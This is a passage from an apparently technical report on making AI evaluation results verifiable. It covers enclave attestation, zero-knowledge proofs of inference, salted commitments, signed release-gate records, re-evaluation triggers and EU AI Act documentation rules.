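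Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a similar chain for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The design has no prototype, but it has two additions that evaluators could use:

- The agency signs a list of the approved digests (model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software) and puts it in a public log before any scoring begins. It can't later declare that whatever happened to run was the approved version.
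- The signed bundle contains one digest of the application as submitted and another of the text after software has removed hidden instructions. The cleaning happens outside the enclave, so an auditor has to repeat it to confirm that the second text came from the first.

Bicakci points out that an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest, and prefers that an independent body keep it. The same applies to a developer that certifies its own models.

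### What an attestation still asks people to trust

Remote attestation replaces trust in the evaluator with trust in the chip maker, among others. Anyone who extracts the chip's signing key can forge any result. Researchers have already attacked several kinds of enclave, for instance by observing side effects of a calculation or by tricking the processor about which memory it is using. Duddu and He exclude such attacks from their analysis. In the Nitro prototype, Amazon both made the enclave technology and owned the machine, two roles a customer might want to keep separate.

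Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on chips from several makers, so that somebody who doubts one maker can rely on another's attestation. But this puts the secret weights in several places, and one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

People also have to trust the measured code. A measurement is a digest, so it is useful only if somebody has read the code and can build the same image from it. An enclave could load the right weights, hash them correctly and then forward every question to a better model on another server. The attestation would still be valid, and only someone who read the code would notice. Attestable Audits has the same problem with its test code, which is secret. Code that always returned "pass" would also get a valid attestation, so the public relies on the regulator who approved the test code.

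An engineer can also measure the wrong thing. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) used a software imitation of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores measurements in registers and signs them. One register was meant to identify the model, but he filled it with the digest of a label instead of a model file. The check reported a mismatch when he added a different label's digest, and it rejected both an old statement and a forged outcome. But if somebody had replaced the model file and kept the label, the register would have stayed the same and the check would have passed.

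Sokolov acknowledges this and calls the experiment a demonstration of feasibility. A real system could easily have the same fault by accident, perhaps because a script measures the string "grasping-policy-2.3.1" rather than the weight file. The team can check for this by changing one byte of the weight file and seeing whether the attestation changes.

### Proving a score without revealing the weights

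A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For an evaluation, the statement would be "I have weights with digest h, and this type of model with those weights gives answer y to question x." The verifier learns h, x and y, but not the weights.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used a kind of proof that is short and quick to check. Their software converts the model into a long list of equations, which all hold only if every step of the calculation is correct. It then produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them. The developer runs the model on each test question as usual and makes a proof for each answer afterwards.

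The simplest way to publish the result is to bundle all the proofs. Anyone can check them and recompute the score, but the bundle also reveals every answer, and a competitor could use those answers to train a copy of the model. The alternative is to publish another proof that covers only the final score. This keeps the answers private, but somebody then has to check the code that calculated the score.

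The main limitation is cost. These figures are for a single run of each model:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

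The language model took much longer than the image generator despite having fewer parameters, partly because it uses each of them more often. A run of a language model produces only one token. Even for a multiple-choice test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers, the proofs would take

1,000 × 2,781 s ≈ 32 days

on one machine, although other machines could share the work.

The proof covers only the calculation, so a developer could train a model on the test questions, get a perfect score and produce a valid proof of it. The type of model also becomes public, because the proof's equations depend on it.

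### Rounding, randomness and repeating a test

Running a test again usually won't produce exactly the same answers, even if everybody is honest, so an auditor who is allowed to see the weights can't rely on exact matches as a substitute for enclaves and proofs.

Sampling is one reason. Suppose that two runs pick the same next token 99% of the time, as long as they have agreed so far. The chance that a 500-token answer matches all the way through is

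0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

Recording the random seed helps only if the second run uses the same sampling program and starts it in the same state.

Rounding can make the same model give different outputs even at temperature 0. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the large number, 1000.4 rounds to 1000, and so does the next sum. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1000.8, which rounds to 1001. A GPU adds thousands of numbers at once, in an order that depends on the program and on how many requests it is handling together. The resulting difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, just as compression can.

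Comparing overall scores instead is a weak test, as it is for models behind an API. An enclave works even if nobody can reproduce the model's answers, because it signs the ones the model gave. A zero-knowledge proof requires a calculation with exactly one correct result, so its designers have to remove any ambiguity from the arithmetic.

### How far proofs had come by 2026

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves which model ran by replacing the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic in which every rounding step has one right answer. His system took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, at what he puts as a cost of 6.4 cents. The proof was 135 megabytes, and checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core. Sable also covers sampling and the stopping rule, so one proof applies to a whole answer.

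Such a proof applies to the whole-number model, which differs from the original. The two versions of Qwen2.5-32B agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The effect on scores can be smaller: whole-number versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. An evaluator should still credit the score to the whole-number version, and the result applies to users only if they receive that version.

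Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends the system for open models. He also describes FlashProve, a rival system from Anthropic that hides the weights. It proved runs of a third party's four-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, which is another distinct artefact with that name.

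| System | Model | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 6.5 minutes for one run | Yes |
| Sable (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B | 1.5 minutes for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

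The table gives only a rough idea of progress, because the zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and the systems ran on different hardware. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one output token, the most likely one after the given text, which is enough for a multiple-choice question but not for an essay. At the speed in the table, proving the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours on one GPU, for a model more than a million times larger than nanoGPT.

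Some researchers save time by checking only part of the calculation. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate values with a digest in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a few of them. Any single check might miss cheating, and the proof must include some of the model's weights, which is a drawback if they are secret. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the calculation for a sample of a model's layers. Its largest test, on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, was run only once.

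In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to prove that the recorded model produced a given response, even when the prompt is hidden, without changing how the provider runs the model. This goal would help evaluators of closed APIs most. However, his main timed example used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time, and he hasn't yet completed the argument that this version of the proof reveals nothing.

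### Why a system prompt needs a salt

Enclaves and proofs both involve publishing digests of things that must stay private. Such a digest serves as a *commitment*, which fixes the private item so that its owner can't change it before revealing it. A commitment should also hide the item until then, which a plain digest doesn't always do.

A hash doesn't hide text that somebody can guess. Suppose an outsider knows all of a shop chatbot's secret system prompt except the largest refund the bot may approve. The outsider can write out the prompt with every whole-dollar amount from $1 to $1,000, hash all 1,000 versions and see which digest matches, all in a fraction of a second. A hashed answer to a single multiple-choice question is even easier to recover, because there are only four options to try. Duddu and He state in an appendix that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them, which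 is wrong in these cases.

The solution is to add a *salt*, a long random number, before hashing:

c = H(r ‖ m),

where m is the prompt and r is 32 random bytes that the owner keeps secret. The outsider would now have to guess r as well, out of 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. To reveal the prompt to an auditor, the owner hands over r and m, and the auditor recomputes c. Duddu and He themselves mention salts for the private values in their batches of results.

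Weights don't need a salt because nobody can guess billions of numbers. An outsider can only test files they already have. Such a test could expose a company that was secretly serving somebody else's open model unchanged, but that is a weak reason to add a salt. Without a salt, M also stays the same in every record, so people can compare records.

The configuration digest, S, needs more care because it covers a document that includes the system prompt. If the other settings are public, S allows the same kind of guessing. The evaluator can put c in that document in place of a secret prompt and then hash the document as usual. They should:

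- keep r safe, because nobody can open the commitment without it;
- reuse c while the prompt stays the same, or S will change although the system hasn't;
- choose a new r for each new prompt, because revealing one prompt also reveals its salt.

### Proving what users receive later

A developer can run a flawless attested test on Monday and serve a cheaper model on Tuesday. Monday's attestation and proof would not reveal the switch, because they cover only the test run.

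The last step of Attestable Audits deals with this by serving the model from an enclave too. This works only if users, or the software they use, check the attestation for their own connection. Otherwise, a provider could keep one enclave running the audited model for inspectors and send everyone else to ordinary servers.

With proofs, the provider would ideally prove every answer, but that is expensive. South and colleagues suggest delivering each answer at once and proving it only if somebody asks. If a provider uses a cheaper model for 5% of requests and customers demand proofs for 60 answers chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is

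1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

A proof in Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, so proving even 1% of requests would increase the provider's computing time by nearly half. Each proof covers only the answer that somebody challenged.

Sampling gives a dishonest provider another way to cheat. At temperature 1, the genuine model could produce almost any short answer with the right random numbers, so the provider could search for numbers that would make it give the cheaper model's answer. Solberg prevents this by deriving the random numbers from a value that the customer supplies with the request. If a provider offers neither attested serving nor proofs, outsiders can only run statistical tests on its answers.

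## Checking a stored result against the version being released

At the release gate, a team releasing its own model has to decide whether each stored result still applies to the version about to go out. The team has the files, so it can compare digests, whereas outsiders often have to rely on statistical tests.

### The gate's checks

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, who measured stale results in public pipelines, also built a release gate and defined what it should accept. Every test has a *contract*, a short document that lists the inputs the test depends on, how long a result stays valid and who may sign it. The gate takes the stored record for each required test and checks that:

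1. somebody whom the contract authorises for this test signed the record, and the signature is valid;
2. the record contains the digest of the test's current contract;
3. the record is for the same *deployment context*, which means the intended use, the setting and the risk level;
4. the record lists exactly the inputs that the contract declares, and each digest equals that of the same input in the new version;
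5. the result has not expired; and
6. the result is a pass.

If the team has since added an input to the contract, the old record fails the second check even though no file has changed. A passing result for an internal research tool fails the third check if the company now wants to offer the same model to the public. A test of the knowledge stored in the weights gives the same score in either setting, but a public release may need a higher pass mark, so somebody should at least review the result.

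The gate takes the list of required tests from the current rule set, not from the team that wants to release the version. Riskier versions need more tests, so the team has a reason to declare a lower risk level. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla therefore make risk classification a required test too, with its own signed record tied to the deployment context.

A separate program, the scheduler, selects which tests to rerun after a change. The gate never reads the scheduler's output, so a faulty scheduler can waste computing time or delay a release, but it can't cause the release of a version that lacks a valid record for a required test.

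To work with this gate, the minimum record described earlier also needs the contract's digest, the context's digest, and a pass or fail result. If the records are stored as in-toto statements, as Mukhopadhyay and Nalla suggest, it is safer to make the evaluated system the only subject and list the other inputs in the predicate. They suggest using the digests of all the inputs as subjects, but the statement would then apply to each input separately.

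### Nine faults and three gates

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried their gate on twelve invented release scenarios, nine of which contained a manipulation or fault. They compared it with two simpler designs that they consider common. One relies on the scheduler and releases a version if every scheduled test passed. The other checks that each required test has a signed, passing record and that the version names the current rule set. It doesn't check who signed the record or which files the record describes.

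| Manipulation or fault | Trusts the scheduler | Checks signatures only | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler skips a test that it should have repeated | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Team reuses a result from a different deployment | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Somebody edits a failing result after signing | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| Model team signs its own test result | Released | Released | Blocked |
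| Team presents an expired result | Blocked | Released | Blocked |
| Rule set changes before the release | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| Team declares a lower risk level | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Nobody ran a required test | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| An undeclared input changes | Released | Released | Released |
| **Blocked** | **1 of 9** | **3 of 9** | **8 of 9** |

The gate that relies on the scheduler blocked the expired result only because the scheduler correctly reran that test and the new run failed. In the scenario that passed all three gates, the team had changed how it divides people into groups for a fairness test. The group definitions were not on the test's list of inputs, so every digest still matched.

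All three gates also handled the other scenarios correctly. They released two legitimate versions and blocked one that had honestly failed a test.

Blocking eight of the nine faults is limited evidence that the gate works well, because the same people designed the gate and the faults, and most of the faults correspond directly to one of its checks. The result shows that the checks work together, but not how often such faults happen. The experiment also assumes that authorised evaluators report what they measured and keep their signing keys safe.

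The list seems to omit another easy manipulation. The gate needs only one valid, passing record for each test, so a team could repeat a noisy test and present the run that passed. If a version has a 30% chance of passing each time, the chance of at least one pass in five runs is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

To prevent this, evaluators can record every run in a log whose entries nobody can edit, and the release gate can require all the runs for a version.

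The checks themselves are fast. With nine required tests, 95% of the gate's decisions took 0.40 milliseconds or less on a laptop, and with 1,000 tests, 95% took 45 milliseconds or less. Most of that time is spent verifying signatures. These times don't include hashing the model, which can take minutes for a very large one.

### What to do when a digest differs

If a digest doesn't match, the team can compare the manifests and settings to find what changed. It can then repeat every test, repeat only the affected ones, or argue that the change makes no difference to the result.

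Repeating every test takes the least thought, and for simple tests it is cheap. Batzner and colleagues estimate that running a benchmark of 1,000 short questions on a mid-priced model costs about $1, including grading by a second model. Tests of agents cost more. Six runs of CORE-Bench Hard in their database cost between $68 and $412 each, depending on the model and scaffold. Tests that need human experts or real robots can cost even more.

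To repeat only the affected tests, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's scheduler selects:

- every test with a changed input on its list;
- every required test without a valid record, perhaps because the old one expired; and
- any test that an event in service has triggered, such as an incident.

If somebody has changed a file that isn't on any test's list, the scheduler falls back on running all the required tests.

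Skipping a test saves time only if the checks that justify skipping it are quicker than the test. Liu and colleagues looked at 36 reviews by AI models in a research group's workflow. The median review took 737 seconds. Skipping the review would have saved time in all 36 cases if the extra checks took a minute, but in only four if they took 15 minutes.

#### Arguing that two versions are equivalent

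Some arguments for equivalence are nearly conclusive, such as a comparison showing that re-split weight files contain the same tensors as before. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla allow the gate to accept different digests under an explicit rule, such as one that ignores formatting in a settings file. The rule has to be in the rule set so that others can review it.

Most changes need evidence from tests, and a few tests that find no problem prove less than people tend to think. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied a change to the grader of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents modify real software. The grader normally has internet access while it tests each solution, but it can also run offline. The paper tested whether offline grading would reject solutions that the normal grader had accepted.

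It rejected none of the 281 solutions they could evaluate. However, the option changed the test setup only for projects written in Go, which accounted for 59 of the solutions. The other 222 went through the same test twice, so they provide no evidence about the effect of the change.

If n independent cases show no failures, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

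For 59 cases, this gives an upper limit of 4.95% on the failure rate. A team that can tolerate a failure rate of up to 3% would need 99 cases without a failure. The 59 solutions came from only 25 tasks, and solutions to the same task may fail together. Treating each task as one case raises the limit to about 11%.

The choice of cases also matters. Ding and colleagues also tried an offline grader with a stored copy of the software packages each task's reference solution needed. It accepted the reference solution on all 11 selected tasks but rejected 6 of 15 other solutions that the normal grader had accepted. Several of those needed a different version of a package. The researchers chose tasks where this was likely to happen, so 6 in 15 isn't a typical rate. But a team that checked only the reference solutions would have concluded that the two graders were equivalent.

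A team can sometimes argue only that the decision won't change, even though the score may change slightly. In a second study, Ding and colleagues repeated 1,929 stored evaluations of coding agents and found that 23 results differed from the archived ones. In a later comparison, rebuilding the container images changed 16 verdicts, or 0.83%. The best agent stayed the same because it had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up only 87. The researchers knew about this wide margin beforehand, and a decision between two closely matched agents might well have changed.

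### A new system prompt with the same weights

Suppose a company wants to add a sentence to its support chatbot's system prompt: "Keep answers under 100 words." The model's digest, M, stays the same, but the digest of the evaluated system, S, changes. The company has five stored results:

| Test | What the claim covers | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of dangerous chemistry, using the evaluator's own prompt | Weights (M) | Reuse the result |
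| Scan of the model files for malicious code | Model files (M) | Reuse the result |
| Refusal of 300 harmful requests | Whole system (S) | Repeat |
| Accuracy on 1,000 customer questions | Whole system (S) | Repeat |
| Two weeks of attempts by experts to bypass the safeguards | Whole system (S) | Repeat, or argue equivalence |

A sentence about length is reason enough to repeat the refusal test, because the model could save words by leaving out a warning, and a shorter refusal may be less clear. The two automated tests would probably cost a few dollars, so running them is easier than arguing about whether they are necessary.

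The experts' test is the only one where an equivalence argument could save much. The company could take 299 attacks that failed against the old prompt and try them on the new one. If they all fail again, the formula gives an upper limit of just under 1% for the share of such attacks that would now succeed. The true limit is higher if many of the attacks are variations on the same idea. This retest also doesn't cover attacks that exploit the new sentence, because the experts never saw it.

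The company should therefore say that experts tested the previous prompt and that 299 of their failed attacks also failed against the new one. Whoever runs the comparison can sign a separate record with both values of S. The gate should accept that record only if the rule set already allows this kind of argument for this test. Otherwise, a team under pressure to release could invent the rule when it needs it.

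### Two models called o3

The name "o3" covers two OpenAI models with very different results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the version tested in December 2024 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5% in a configuration that used 172 times as much computing power.

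OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. At medium effort it answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%.

At high effort the model answered 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize left that figure off its leaderboard because 37 puzzles were too few. The figure is probably also too high, since the answers that came back first were more often correct. Someone looking for a score near the December one could easily pick it by mistake.

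OpenAI confirmed several differences between the two versions:

- The released o3 is a different model.
- It can process images, while the preview handled only text.
- It has less computing power available for each answer.
- OpenAI tuned it for chat and other products.
- The preview's training included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. OpenAI didn't train the released model directly on that data, though it had probably seen some of it elsewhere.

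With so many changes at once, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. "Low" also means different things in the two tests, a limit on computing power for the preview and one of three effort levels for the released model.

Testing a preview is normal practice, and ARC Prize now calls the earlier version "o3-preview". But a buyer who recorded only "o3: 75.7%" in December would have expected far too much from the model that went on sale in April. A gate that compared digests would have blocked the December result at the fourth check.

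### Triggers for a new evaluation

A digest changes whenever anything does, so somebody still has to decide which changes need a new evaluation. Laws and company commitments often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without giving a clear threshold. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers for models already in service:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider has to do |
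|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a threshold, for example in how reliably they follow a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, document retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

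The chatbot's 100-word limit would set off the component trigger immediately, but it would require a full evaluation only if the repeated tests then showed a large enough change in refusals.

Component triggers are the easiest to apply, because a provider's software can activate them whenever S changes. Abraham and Bucknall's list of components doesn't mention numerical precision, though adding it would be simple. Without it, a provider that compressed its model might have to disclose the compression only if the answers changed enough.

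Capability triggers are more awkward because the provider has to test the model to find out whether it needs testing. A short set of screening tests can solve this, but it needs enough items to distinguish a real change from noise. False alarms also build up with repetition. If an unchanged model has a 5% chance of setting off the trigger in each weekly check, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

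1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

The main objection is that providers can game any threshold. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a provider may optimise its model for the chosen tests while its behaviour changes outside those tests. They suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders run private ones, but expect this to only reduce the problem.

A provider could also stay under the threshold by making a series of small changes. Suppose a drop of two percentage points in the refusal rate requires a new evaluation, and the provider makes five updates that each lower the rate by 1.5 points. If it compares each update only with the one before, the rate can fall by 7.5 points without triggering an evaluation. The provider should instead compare each update with the last version that had a full evaluation.

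The numbers in Abraham and Bucknall's proposal are only illustrations, and choosing real ones means deciding which behaviours matter most. The proposal also works best for hosted models, because once a company has published a model's weights, anybody can modify them and the company has no way of knowing.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act has its most detailed rules on versions and testing for *high-risk* systems, such as certain biometric systems. Before selling one, the provider has to carry out a *conformity assessment*, which means demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also keep technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, this has to include:

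- the version of the system and how it relates to previous versions;
- the versions of relevant software or firmware;
- test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons"; and
- a description of relevant changes over the system's lifetime.

Annex IV does not mention digests. A signed report on "version 2.3.1" would seem to satisfy its wording even if two builds had that label. The signature also appears to be a person's ordinary signature, which doesn't by itself tie the report to particular files.

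A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose.

The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a provider could describe a monthly update and the limits within which performance may change.

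The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that "may affect" compliance. That phrase makes its wording slightly broader than the definition's. Recitals help with interpretation but are not binding.

Comparing digests cannot show whether a modification is substantial. Replacing one comma in a prompt changes S but almost certainly has no legal significance. A new prompt could leave M unchanged and still turn a customer-service chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants, which changes its intended purpose. But if every relevant digest matches, the provider has good evidence that it hasn't modified the system itself.

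The rules are still changing. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, changed Article 43, and the Commission warns that its website still shows the old wording, so anyone applying the article will need the amended text. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to late 2027 or 2028. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still working on guidelines about substantial modification.

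Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Abraham and Bucknall describe its measures for documenting and monitoring models and reporting updates, but find that the Code doesn't clearly define when a change requires disclosure or a new evaluation. Separate Commission guidelines give an indicative threshold based on computing power, which applies mainly to further training. Changing the system prompt requires no training, so it wouldn't meet that threshold.

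The Code comes closer than the Act to requiring a digest. Its model documentation form, as published in July 2025, has an entry for evidence of the model's authenticity. The form suggests a secure hash for models distributed as files and the web address for models offered as a service, though a web address doesn't identify a snapshot. The entry applies only where such evidence is available, so a provider can complete the form without a digest.

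### Correcting a record

Sometimes the stored record itself is wrong, perhaps because of a bug in the harness. Editing it would invalidate the evaluator's signature, and reports that cite the old figure would no longer match their source. Batzner and colleagues set out two alternatives:

- To *supersede* a record, the evaluator publishes a corrected one, and each record points to the other. This suits small errors such as a mistyped identifier.
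- To *retract* a record, the database's maintainers mark it as withdrawn and give a reason. They don't delete it, because other people may need it to reproduce an earlier analysis.

Batzner and colleagues propose handling disagreements in a similar way. In one of their examples, a developer complains that a leaderboard tested its agent with an outdated harness. The maintainers keep the record, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developer to submit a result from the current harness. No dispute has yet arisen to test these procedures.

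Their method adds the pointer or the retraction notice to the old record. This works in a database, but adding anything to a signed record invalidates its signature. Evaluators who sign their records should put the notice in a separate signed statement that identifies the old record by its digest. When the gate checks whether anyone has withdrawn a result, it should count only notices signed by people authorised to sign for that test.

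An accurate record may also need replacing when the rules for using it change. Liu and colleagues studied a research group's archive of 312 records. A program read each record's reports, reviews and calculation files and extracted a numerical limit and a flag called "open". The group later switched to a new version of the program, which interpreted the records differently and sometimes required a particular calculation file. Liu and colleagues ran both versions on the same files.

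The output differed for 11 of the 312 records, or 3.5%. The limit changed value in six of these and appeared or disappeared in four. In the eleventh, the limit and the flag were the same, but the new program attributed the limit to a different source, which a comparison of only the numbers would have missed.

An old approval may no longer be valid even when the output hasn't changed. In one artificial case, the limit stayed the same but the approval cited the previous rules, so the decision had to go back to unresolved. This case shows only that the problem can occur. The 3.5% rate comes from a single archive that outsiders can't inspect, and other archives could have a very different rate.

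Liu and colleagues kept a separate copy of the old records throughout, because rebuilding results can overwrite them. Evaluators should do the same. If a company raises the pass mark for a test from 70% to 75% and the stored score is 78%, it doesn't need to rerun the test, but an authorised person should apply the new mark and sign a new record that refers to the original run. The old record stays in the archive because it shows which rule the company applied to its earlier release.
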